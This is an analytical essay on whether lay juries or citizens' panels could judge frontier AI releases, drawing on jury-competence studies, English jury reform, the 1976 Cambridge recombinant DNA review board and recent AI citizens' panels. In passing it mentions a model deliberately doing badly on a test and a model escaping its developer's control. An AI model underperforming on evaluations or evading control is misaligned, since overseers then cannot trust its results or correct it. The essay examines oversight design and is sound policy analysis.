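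Sir Brian Leveson revived the proposal in his 2025 review of the criminal courts. According to the legal reform charity JUSTICE, he recommended judge-only trials for certain serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud. He also recommended replacing juries with a judge and two magistrates where the likely sentence was three years or less. The government went further in its Courts and Tribunals Bill, giving that second group of cases to a judge alone. *Labour MPs weigh up rebellion over jury trials* (Kenyon, 2026) reports that MPs approved the bill in principle on 10 March 2026, by 304 votes to 203. The same day, 3,200 lawyers asked the prime minister to drop the reforms.

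The fraud clause raised the Ninth Circuit's problem of where to draw the line. The bill lists the offences that a judge may try alone in a complex or lengthy case. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), the shadow justice minister Kieran Mullan objected that a single listed offence would be enough to bring a mixed case within the clause. He proposed requiring every charge to be on the list.

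In October the government dropped the wider plan but kept judge-only trials for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) justifies this by the personal and financial burden that months-long trials place on jurors, and doesn't claim that jurors fail to understand the evidence. Others still make that claim. In a House of Lords exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Trial by Jury*, a peer traced the idea back to Roskill and described these trials as very long, very expensive and often very difficult for juries.

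The Bar Council, which represents barristers, welcomed the retreat. Barrister Magazine's *‘Justice prevails’* quotes the council's chair, Kirsty Brimelow, as saying that the law already allows applications for judge-only fraud trials. Parliament has repealed the power it designed for fraud, so she may have meant one of the remaining general powers, such as the one for cases with a danger of jury tampering.

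Rutherford writes in *Jury trials are still under threat* that the changed bill passed the Commons in mid-October. UK Parliament lists a Lords briefing on it dated 22 October. In November, JUSTICE published a briefing for the report stage, one of the last steps in the Lords, so the fraud clause was not yet law.

If the problem is the burden on jurors, shorter hearings and better pay might solve it without replacing anyone. That burden can also affect how competent the jury is. Pope cites two lawyers who observed in 1979 that courts usually excuse managers, accountants and engineers from very long trials because they can't leave their jobs for months. A long trial may therefore lose the jurors best able to follow it, and a year-long AI panel would risk the same.

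In the English dispute, the alternative to a jury can also be laypeople. Unpaid magistrates, most of whom are not lawyers, hear about 90% of criminal cases, according to a former magistrate who spoke in the same Lords exchange. Rutherford doubts that they are ready for the more serious cases the bill would send them, writing that they receive ten days of training before they start and need to sit only 13 days a year. But they have a legal adviser in court, and most of their cases are much simpler than a large fraud.

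### What a trial gives its jury

Even the strongest defence of juries in complex cases applies only to juries in a trial, where other people do much of the work. In *Boise Cascade*, one of the cases in which an American judge refused a jury, the parties produced more than 900,000 documents. No juror could read them all, but the lawyers on each side could search them and had a reason to find what the other side would rather leave out.

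They could do so because the law made both sides disclose documents. An American civil court can also order witnesses to testify under oath and penalise a party that hides evidence. Musk's lawyers obtained OpenAI's internal messages and private notes by its president, Greg Brockman, in this way. An AI panel that had only a company's promise to cooperate would have to rely on what the company chose to hand over.

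Disclosure is of little use without an opponent who can afford to search the documents. Musk, one of the richest people in the world, could afford it and had a personal grievance. People who would be harmed by a future cyberattack don't yet know it, and most could not pay for such a case. Criminal courts deal with this by having the state pay a prosecutor. A law could similarly fund an office to argue against the release of dangerous models, although its independence would depend on who set its budget.

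Judges support juries partly by settling disputes that jurors can't. OpenAI, for example, might refuse to show a panel the details of a test on the grounds that they would help attackers. Accepting the refusal and insisting on disclosure would both be risky. In a court, a judge can read a disputed document in private and decide whether the objection is genuine. Judges also explain the legal rule, exclude irrelevant material and overturn verdicts that the evidence can't support. An AI panel would need a chair with similar powers whom the company could neither appoint nor dismiss.

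A fixed question is the easiest of these supports to copy, because someone only has to write it down before the hearing. The People's AI Constitution Council would have a fixed question, but nobody would be assigned to challenge its briefing. Bagg's citizen oversight jury is closer to a trial, because it would also hear advocates for both sides. To review a private company, it would still need a right to the company's records and someone to enforce that right.

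Giving an AI panel all of these supports would take time. The television maker Zenith sued in 1974, and the Supreme Court ruled twelve years later. Musk filed his federal suit in 2024, and the jury answered in 2026. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. Lawmakers could save some of that time by requiring a developer to keep its test records in order while it builds a model, and to give the opposing advocates access before it seeks permission to release it. Without such a rule, the panel might be judging a model that people had already used for a year or two.

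## What research on juries shows about technical evidence

Lempert complained in 1981 that courts were arguing about jurors' abilities without testing them. Researchers have since reviewed complex trials, filmed real deliberations and quizzed mock jurors on what they understood. In most trials nobody knows for certain what the right verdict was, so researchers have to measure jurors' competence indirectly, and no method captures it fully.

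### Comparing juries with judges

The best-known method compares a jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges what verdict they would have given in trials that juries decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 criminal trials, and they agreed equally often in civil cases. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison on 318 trials for serious crimes in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, with judges writing down their verdicts before the juries gave theirs. The results were almost the same as Kalven and Zeisel's.

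| Outcome (deadlocked juries split evenly between convicting and acquitting) | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

If jurors often went wrong because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often in complex cases. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, looked for this in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. They used the judges' answers to distinguish three aspects of complexity: difficult evidence, difficult law and the quantity of information. None was significantly related to how often judge and jury agreed. Kalven and Zeisel had found similar rates of disagreement in easy and difficult cases, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that complexity explained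 disagreement in the cases they studied.

A better explanation is that juries want stronger proof before they convict. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. In 35 of the 149 cases rated from 3 to 5, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, while the reverse happened in only 10. Values also matter. According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel traced 34% of disagreements to the facts alone, 21% to values alone (such as a broader idea of self-defence than the law allows), and 45% to both.

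Agreement with a judge doesn't prove that a verdict is right. Most defendants who go to trial are convicted, so judges and juries would often agree by chance. The judges in the 1950s study would have convicted in 83% of the trials, and the juries convicted in 67%. If both had ignored the evidence and convicted at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 61% of the time. They actually disagreed in 22% of the trials. If each of those trials had only one right verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong every time they disagreed, so judges or juries as a group must have been wrong in at least 11% of all the trials.

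Judges and juries can also be wrong together. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. A persuasive but mistaken expert could mislead both judge and jury, which would raise the agreement rate. So the findings on complexity count against the idea that complex evidence confuses juries but not judges, but they don't rule out that it confuses both.

That is still a useful answer to Lempert's question of whether judges do any better. Hans argues that the judge is the right comparison because a judge would decide the case if the jury didn't. But the alternative to a lay panel on frontier AI is usually the company's own specialists or a technical regulator. Even if a panel would probably do about as well as a judge, lawmakers still wouldn't know how it would compare with those specialists or regulators.

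### Thirteen complex trials

Lempert (1993) took a more direct approach in *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, a sequel to his 1981 article. He collected thirteen long or technical trials in which scholars or journalists had seriously investigated how well the jury coped, including disputes over trade secrets, polluted groundwater, asbestos, junk bonds and competition law. He rated eleven of the thirteen verdicts highly or moderately defensible.

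Hans describes what went wrong in the weaker verdicts. In the asbestos case, several people with lung disease, some much sicker than others, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person, so the jury compensated everyone as though they would all become as ill as the sickest. In the groundwater case, jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant, and his answer confused them further. They guessed wrongly and gave inconsistent answers, and their decision was overturned.

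Lempert blamed these failures more on the lawyers and the court than on the jurors, which seems fair. An AI panel could therefore make the same mistakes even with capable members, if it hears only one side's expert or answers a question that an official has drafted badly.

The trade secrets case is more encouraging. The chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but Lempert thought all but one of them favoured a sensible outcome, because they could decide the dispute fairly without understanding the chemistry as a scientist would.

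Thirteen trials is a small sample, and Lempert rated the verdicts himself. "Defensible" is also a lower standard than "correct", since a reasonable person could defend either verdict in many close cases. Other researchers who interviewed jurors were less reassured. Joseph Sanders, for example, concluded in 1998 that a jury hearing evidence on toxicology and epidemiology had not fully understood the case, though he too thought the lawyers and the judge may have contributed to the problem.

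### Fifty Arizona juries

Interviews depend on what jurors remember and are willing to admit. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues got more direct evidence by filming the deliberations of fifty real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions for witnesses.

The researchers used these questions to test the common worry that jurors who can't follow an expert will fall back on superficial signs such as an impressive CV. The fifty juries asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others probed the basis for the expert's conclusions. Similarly, jurors in the films discussed credentials but focused on whether the expert was right. Those who understood the evidence best explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

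Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, conclude from a wider review that juries usually use reasonable strategies to weigh conflicting evidence but are occasionally misled by them. The Arizona questions are good evidence that jurors try to judge the content of testimony, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because a juror can ask an excellent question and misunderstand the answer. To measure understanding, researchers need a trial in which they know the right answers.

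### The robbery trial in Delaware

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reports how well 480 people understood the biology in a filmed trial. They had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but weren't needed. In autumn 2003, they watched the 70-minute film and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

The film was based on a real case. A masked man robbed a bank and discarded a sweatshirt, and police found two hairs in its hood. The hairs contained too little material for an ordinary DNA test, so the FBI compared their mitochondrial DNA with the defendant's, and the two matched. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and people inherit it only from their mothers. It identifies people less precisely than ordinary DNA because everyone in the same maternal line shares it, and so do some unrelated people. Most of the jurors had never heard of it.

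The jurors learned the basics well. After deliberating, 89% knew that ordinary DNA is better than mitochondrial DNA at identifying people. The researchers had planted a false lead, a half-brother of the defendant with the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts explained that this ruled him out as the source of the hairs, but 90% of jurors worked it out. This is more impressive than remembering a fact, because they had to apply a rule they had just learned.

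Jurors found it harder to follow a dispute about how many men the DNA test would fail to rule out. Some people carry two slightly different versions of mitochondrial DNA, a condition called heteroplasmy. To allow for this, the FBI doesn't rule someone out if his DNA differs from the sample at just one point. But its expert counted only exact matches and estimated that the test would fail to rule out about 6 white men in the area. The defence expert included the near matches and got 57. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant didn't have it, which was a mistake because the dispute was about other men. About two-thirds of jurors answered correctly that heteroplasmy still mattered, but in the filmed deliberations some accepted the prosecutor's argument.

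On eight factual questions, jurors averaged 5.6 correct answers before deliberating and 5.8 afterwards. All of them deliberated and answered the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of this small gain. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education gained the most. The jurors' median estimate of the probability of guilt rose more noticeably, from 80% to 90%. Discussion may have helped them combine the DNA evidence with the other evidence, but a panel's growing confidence is not a reliable sign that it understands more.

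### Mistakes with probabilities

In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) examined how the same jurors handled the numbers. By both experts' figures, the test ruled out more than 99% of white men, but only 69% of jurors agreed that it excluded at least 99% of the population. Some of the rest had good reasons for their "wrong" answer on the questionnaire. The FBI had based its figures on about 5,000 people, sampled from blood banks, paternity cases and similar sources, and one juror pointed out that nobody knew whether these people resembled the town's population.

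It is harder to excuse the 40% who agreed that the match was worthless because other men could have left the hairs. On the defence's own figures, about 1 in 500 other men would match, so a match multiplies the odds that the hairs are the defendant's by about 500. If the rest of the evidence put the chance at 1%, the match would raise it to about 84%, assuming that the laboratory made no mistake and the database is representative. Kaye and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire exaggerates how often jurors made this error. In deliberations, jurors more often made the reasonable point that 57 possible sources left room for doubt.

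Some jurors made the opposite mistake by treating a 1% chance that an innocent man would match as a 1% chance that a man who matches is innocent. Of the 330 jurors who accepted the 99% figure, 55% also agreed that there was about a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime. But a juror could reach the 1% figure legitimately by combining the match with the other evidence, and 39% of the jurors who had rejected the 99% figure gave the same answer. Kaye and colleagues subtracted 39% from 55% and put the true rate of this error at very roughly 16%.

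More jurors gave the DNA evidence too little weight than too much, which is somewhat surprising given the worry that statistics sway juries too easily. Those who understood it least were the least persuaded by it. Jurors who wrote nothing correct when asked to define mitochondrial DNA put the chance of guilt at 55% on average, compared with 74% for those who made at least two correct statements. Hans and colleagues caution that this gap may instead reflect better-educated jurors favouring the prosecution. But if poor understanding does make people discount statistics, a lay panel overseeing AI might dismiss good evidence of danger as readily as good evidence of safety.

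### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

The Delaware researchers also tested four aids that courts can give jurors: permission to take notes, the right to send questions to an outside DNA expert, a checklist, and a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Ten juries had none of these, and ten had all four. The others could take notes, and most of them had one more aid. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) summarises the results.

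| Aid | How jurors used it | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 88% took notes | No gain found |
| Questions to an expert | 22% asked one | No gain found |
| Checklist | 85% reviewed it while deliberating | Better on one test than all jurors without a checklist |
| Notebook | 92% said it helped them remember and understand | Better on two tests than all jurors without a notebook |

The evidence for the gains in the last two rows is weak. When the researchers compared each group with the ten juries that had no aids, they found no significant differences. The gains appeared only in other comparisons, such as between everyone who had a notebook and everyone who didn't. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Jurors who used their checklist also did better than those who ignored it, but they may just have been more conscientious. *Testing the Effects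 of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004), the full report of the experiment, calls the picture "mixed".

Jurors believed that all four aids helped. This affects how to read Heuer and Penrod's conclusion that questions were the most useful aid when the evidence or the law was complex. They randomly assigned note-taking and questions to real trials but relied on questionnaires about the trial, while the Delaware researchers tested what jurors knew. Questions may make jurors feel better informed without improving their scores, or they may work better in a real trial, where the witnesses themselves can answer.

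The checklist is easy to copy. It split the DNA evidence into questions, starting with whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's. Jurors who answered no were told that the hair analysis could not help them identify him. Later questions covered whether the two samples matched, which expert had correctly calculated the number of possible sources, and how likely it was that the hairs were the defendant's. An AI panel could start by asking whether the company had tested the version of the model it planned to release. If it hadn't, members would know to give the results less weight before they began debating them.

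### Hearing from a second expert

The asbestos verdict went wrong partly because the defence didn't call an opposing expert, who might have helped more than any checklist. But Hans describes a 2008 experiment in which Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera found a serious drawback to using opposing experts. They gave members of the public a written summary of a case in which an expert for the defence relied on either good or bad research. Some participants also got testimony from an expert on the other side.

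Participants could tell good research from bad to some extent. The second expert made them more sceptical of the first even when the research was good, and didn't make them any better at telling the difference. In an earlier experiment by Kovera and others, cross-examination didn't help university students notice weak research either.

In 2021, Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested the effect of opposing experts on fingerprint evidence. A defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to support a conclusion, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method's substantial error rates, which jurors could have used to judge the evidence for themselves, was less effective. However, in a 2024 study of firearms evidence, Garrett and two other colleagues found that an expert who described research on the method's limitations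 reduced the impact of the prosecution's testimony.

These results complicate the case for adversarial hearings. The unsophisticated listener in Milgrom and Roberts's theory accepts only what each side proves, but Levett and Kovera's participants discounted sound evidence because someone had disputed it. A company facing damaging results from an outside tester could exploit this by hiring an expert to dispute them.

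Whether that would work depends on the burden of proof. Members who can't choose between two experts will block a release if the company has to prove that the model is safe, and allow it if opponents have to prove that the model is dangerous. Opposing experts still seem worth having, because someone has to bring out the facts that the first expert omitted. But a panel also needs help deciding which of the two has the better evidence.

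### Reading a model evaluation

Hans explains that jurors make sense of a trial by building a story from the evidence and their own knowledge of the world, and may disregard evidence that doesn't fit. The Delaware jurors had an advantage here that an AI panel would lack, because most people know roughly how a bank robbery goes. A model evaluation might consist of a failure rate, a comparison with an earlier model and a margin of error, and few people have the experience to judge whether such results make sense.

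Evaluations also rely heavily on research methods, which many people never learn. According to survey figures that Hans cites, 60% of American adults can identify the value of a control group and 50% can recognise a scientific hypothesis. If a company reports that 30 of 100 beginners completed a dangerous laboratory procedure using its model, a panel can't tell whether the model helped until it knows how many beginners completed the procedure without it.

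Jurors' mistakes with probabilities could easily recur in AI oversight. Suppose that 1 in 50 models is dangerous, and that a test catches every dangerous model but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 20 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 29% chance of being dangerous. Someone who made the same mistake as the jurors who confused the two kinds of 1% would think a flagged model had a 5% chance of being safe, and so a 95% chance of being dangerous. A clean result can also mislead. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

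The way a company presents a number can also affect how people judge it. Hans reports that people find a DNA match more impressive when told the probability of a chance match is 0.001 than when told it is 1 in 1,000. A company could similarly choose whichever format makes a failure rate sound smaller. Requiring companies to report failure rates in both formats would add almost no work.

More teaching should help with some of this. The Delaware jurors learned from a film of little more than an hour, while a panel could spend days on the basics. But knowledge doesn't remove bias. In one study that Hans describes, law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their opinions. In another, people who knew more about science judged information about climate change with more bias. Panel members who arrive convinced that AI is harmless, or that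 it will kill everyone, may use their training to find fault with results they dislike.

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who can explain the methods to the rest. About one in six of the Delaware jurors had moderate or substantial work experience in science or mathematics. At that rate, a random jury of eight has about a three in four chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of twenty has a 97% chance. Wilmington has a large chemical industry, so the chances might be lower elsewhere. A panelist with this experience would more likely be a nurse or a chemist than an AI researcher. They could explain why a test needs a control group, but probably couldn't tell whether a model had deliberately done badly on it.

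## Citizen panels and mixed committees on technical questions

Unlike the Delaware jurors, who heard a dispute that lawyers had prepared, a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to gather its own evidence in 1976 on a question that divided Nobel laureates. It was asked to advise the city on whether Harvard and MIT could safely carry out recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join DNA from different organisms and usually grow the result in bacteria. This is the closest precedent for a citizens' panel on frontier AI, because the technology was new, the people who understood it best wanted to use it, and nobody had data on the worst outcomes.

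### How Cambridge stopped the research

Biologists themselves warned that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, and in 1974 many of them agreed to put off some experiments. The next year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on those discussions. The NIH sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory has restricted access and low air pressure, so that air doesn't flow out. A P4 laboratory also has airlocks, showers and waste treatment.

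*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard planned a P3 laboratory and announced a public meeting about it in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a later meeting. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years over parking and land, called public hearings after a local weekly put the story on its cover.

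The hearings went badly as a way of weighing evidence. Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople, as a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows. That made the vocabulary easier but not the risks. Cambridge Day (2026) recalls that questioners asked whether there was "zero risk" and that scientists answered with probabilities, which went down poorly. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides. (Science for the People was a left-wing group of scientists that opposed the research.)

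On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended to about seven months, and asked for a review board. Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People objected at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments.

### The members and their powers

James Sullivan, the city manager, set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research, along with a few neutral citizens. He rejected this because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. Sullivan answered that the city had to decide only because biologists disagreed about the danger, so it would be hard to find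 one without a settled opinion. He also thought that scientists with an interest in the experiments should not control them.

He therefore picked residents himself, without a lottery. The nine members included the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital, a businessman and former mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University. The commissioner chaired the board at first but gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, which may be why a January 1977 newspaper report refers to eight members.

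None of the board's members did biological research, but several could read a technical report without much help. A lottery would rarely produce a group of nine with so much medical training, so the board is weaker evidence about randomly selected citizens than people sometimes suggest.

The board could hire scientific consultants and clerks with Sullivan's approval. It could "ask for and receive" laboratory plans, and reports from the committees that Harvard and MIT had set up to review biological hazards. Sullivan also asked the universities to let the health commissioner attend those committees' meetings and to send him the minutes. His letter set no penalty for refusing, but the universities had a strong reason to cooperate because the moratorium held up their most sensitive experiments while the board worked.

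### What the board heard and recommended

The board spent 75 hours hearing at least 35 people and another 25 hours deliberating, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the witnesses ranged from NIH officials and famous supporters of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Sullivan had kept partisans off the board, but it still heard from them. Every member helped decide which issues remained unresolved.

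Technicians were useful witnesses because they knew how people behave in a laboratory on an ordinary day. Krimsky wrote, in comments that Park and Thacher printed, that some members came to doubt that the results of safety tests done under ideal conditions would hold in practice. He added that supporters who called the research free of risk often relied on analogies and evolutionary theory instead of hard data. A non-expert can notice this by asking what anyone measured, although judging the quality of an analogy takes an expert.

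Scheffler reports that the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. The board can't have applied this standard very literally, because the evidence Krimsky describes would not have met it. In January 1977 its members unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions.

The most important precaution was to use a weakened strain of bacteria, known as EK-2, that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who had taken over as chairman, traced the idea to a study at the University of Michigan. Hayes expected that some experiments then restricted to P4 laboratories might later move to P3, and thought the weaker strain would add safety "at not much trouble to the researcher". This is a sensible way for laypeople to handle a dispute they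 can't settle. The board only had to know that one side's precaution was little trouble compared with the harm it might prevent, not how likely an escape was.

The board also wanted a city biohazards committee, health studies and monitoring for escaped organisms. It asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could detect diseases that take years to appear. In February the council unanimously made almost all of the board's local recommendations law. The ordinance also banned P4 research. According to the National Library of Medicine, it required the universities to include technicians on their biohazard committees and to give staff safety training.

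George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told the Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the EK-2 rule was strict enough for a P4 laboratory. Because the praise came from both sides and not just the winners, it is better evidence that the members understood the dispute and treated both sides fairly, but it does not suggest that they set the right level of caution.

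That caution hindered other biologists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or farther away until their own laboratory was ready.

Fifty years later, nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This supports the board's decision to let the work proceed and suggests that some of its extra rules were unnecessary. But a careless board that approved everything would have had the same safety record, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well the members reasoned, and Hayes's account of the EK-2 rule is more informative.

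### Why the board could do its job

Park and Thacher give much of the credit to a minority of local scientists who challenged Harvard, MIT and the NIH. These critics were much like the well-informed opponents in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, because several worked in the same department as the people they criticised and could see the plans for the laboratory. Outside critics of a frontier developer seldom know that much about its next model.

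The moratorium mattered at least as much. It gave the members time to learn and put the burden of waiting on the universities rather than the public. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, and the Cambridge board would hardly have had time to hear its witnesses in that period.

The members' job was also manageable because specialists had already written the NIH guidelines. The board could consider what to add to them instead of writing safety rules from scratch. Frontier AI has no comparable public rulebook, and each developer writes its own.

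The board's narrow remit kept it from examining wider social and ethical questions, as its report acknowledged. It was to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Park and Thacher, who otherwise admired its work, regretted that it did not examine who would gain from genetic engineering and how people might use it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who remembers the period, told the Crimson that almost all the concern was about accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse. A panel on AI could make the same mistake if it examined only whether a model might escape its developer's control and not what criminals could do with it.

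Scheffler quotes the board's view that its mixed membership kept out the "empathy factor", meaning sympathy for universities that might lose grants or researchers. That helped the board resist pressure from Harvard. But losing research does harm, and a body that decides how much risk to accept should weigh that harm, even if it doesn't let the people harmed make the decision.

Some of the board's admirers doubted that anyone could repeat its success. Park and Thacher pointed out that it depended on a city manager who chose its members well. They didn't think a lottery would solve this, because randomly chosen members would still be too deferential towards experts unless some had experience of standing up to them. Sullivan had wanted a board without prior opinions, but one member, Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People. Krimsky also wrote one of the main histories of the controversy,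 and *A Controversy On Tape* notes that reviewers accused it of bias because he had sat on the board.

### How the city's oversight faded

The city had trouble maintaining the board's recommendations after passing them. By the spring of 1979 its new biohazards committee had lost so many members that the chair warned it would be unable to enforce the rules. In 1980 Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory, sent the committee a letter which revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the rules two years earlier, when it passed another ordinance.

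Biogen helped revive them. According to Scheffler, the company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and preferred strict rules it could plan around over a neighbouring town that might suddenly ban its work. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused an annual review of its permit, and the city settled for an annual inspection.

When members of the old board met again to question Biogen, they discussed a problem that scientists at Asilomar would probably not have considered. Many homes near the site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which often leaked into basements. The company promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers. People who lived nearby had knowledge relevant to the risk, even if they knew no biology.

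Over the next few years, the city came to want the tax revenue. Vellucci cast the only vote against the revised rules in 1981. The head of another biotechnology company, the Genetics Institute, remembered that before a hearing in 1982 Vellucci, then mayor, privately promised to "roast" him in public but told him not to worry, because the city wanted the company. Vellucci's interests had moved closer to those of the companies he was questioning without anyone having to bribe him.

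About 130 companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and the city still has a biosafety committee. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the city's strict ordinance unexpectedly made it attractive to business. Frontier developers might similarly prefer predictable oversight to the risk of a sudden ban. But the committee's early decline suggests that a lay body needs someone permanent to fill empty seats and notice if it loses its legal powers.

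### Who chooses the evidence for a citizens' assembly

The Cambridge board had months to decide what it needed to know. Members of a citizens' assembly usually have a few weekends, so the organisers decide much of this for them. A government or other sponsor sets the question. The organisers then typically appoint an advisory group of specialists and interested parties to check the briefing and suggest speakers. Members question the speakers and can often ask for others, but the assembly may be nearly over by the time they know whom they want to hear.

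The information a panel receives can matter more than its discussion. In 2003, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer published a study of twelve Australian jurors who had considered what to do about a road through a Queensland rainforest. The jurors' views changed mostly while they were gathering information, before formal deliberation began. A single jury of twelve can't establish a general rule. But if other panels behave the same way, even a fair chair could do little to correct a one-sided briefing.

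Denmark gave its panels more control. From 1987, its Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which about fifteen citizens prepared over two weekends, wrote their own questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. The first was on genetic engineering, and Britain used the method for a conference on plant biotechnology in 1994. But panel members generally chose experts from a list the organisers had drawn up, so they wouldn't notice if it left out a critic they had never heard of.

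Since 2010, panels of about two dozen Oregon voters have reviewed some of the state's ballot measures by questioning the campaigns for and against them. The organisers don't have to identify the best critics, because the critics have already formed a campaign. This approach is difficult to copy for an AI model that the public has not yet heard of.

In 2016 the South Australian government asked a citizens' jury of about 350 people whether to pursue a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission had supported the idea, relying on consultants' predictions of very large profits. The jurors also heard from critics of those predictions, and two-thirds of them rejected the plan under any circumstances. They couldn't recalculate the profits, but they could see that the forecast rested on uncertain assumptions about a market that did not yet exist. Supporters of the plan could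 object that the jurors threw out a reasonable estimate because somebody disputed it, as people did with sound research in Levett and Kovera's experiment. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the jurors were responding to the uncertain assumptions or only to the dispute.

### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had unusually heavy expert support. The government asked its 150 members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. A governance committee planned the sessions and chose many of the speakers. The committee was mostly made up of climate specialists, experts on public participation and representatives of business and unions, and two citizens drawn by lot joined them for each session. Another group of specialists advised the convention's members as they developed their proposals, and lawyers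 helped turn the results into legal text.

Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the convention and examined whether all this help had taken the decisions away from the citizens. They concluded in 2022 that the organisers and experts contributed a great deal, but that members kept their creativity and their freedom to choose. The members' decision not to propose reviving the planned rise in France's carbon tax, which had set off the yellow vest protests in 2018, supports this conclusion, since many economists regard such taxes as the cheapest way to cut emissions.

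The study is less informative about the options that members never heard. Nobody ran a second convention with different speakers, so it is not known how far the choice of speakers shaped the proposals. Even if members chose freely among the options they heard, they may have depended on whoever picked the speakers. Members also had to trust the lawyers who did the drafting to preserve the meaning of what they had agreed.

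Giraudet and colleagues also found that working closely with experts helped members agree with one another but did not win much support from the wider public. The members had spent months learning things that most people had not. For the same reason, a lay panel that approved an unpopular AI model after a long briefing might have trouble explaining its decision to the public.

### Citizens' panels on AI

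Panels on AI have mostly discussed general principles. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read a briefing, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. By the end, a majority in each country thought AI's impact had been positive.

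Learning more about AI may have made people more favourable towards it, or the briefing may have presented it favourably. Surveys before and after the event can't separate these explanations, because every participant received the same kind of material. Researchers could test this by giving some groups a briefing written by the company's critics. The agenda was also comfortable for Meta, which asked for advice on how chatbots should talk to people but not on whether to release them.

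The British campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI in November 2023, independently of the AI companies. Eleven members of the public attended events held alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit, talked to experts and wrote recommendations within days. They wanted citizens to have a lasting role in governing AI. The panel showed that people can form coherent views about AI quickly, but its members mostly heard speakers the event organisers had chosen.

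In 2019, a British project asked two juries of 18 people each to spend five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that jurors favoured accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice.

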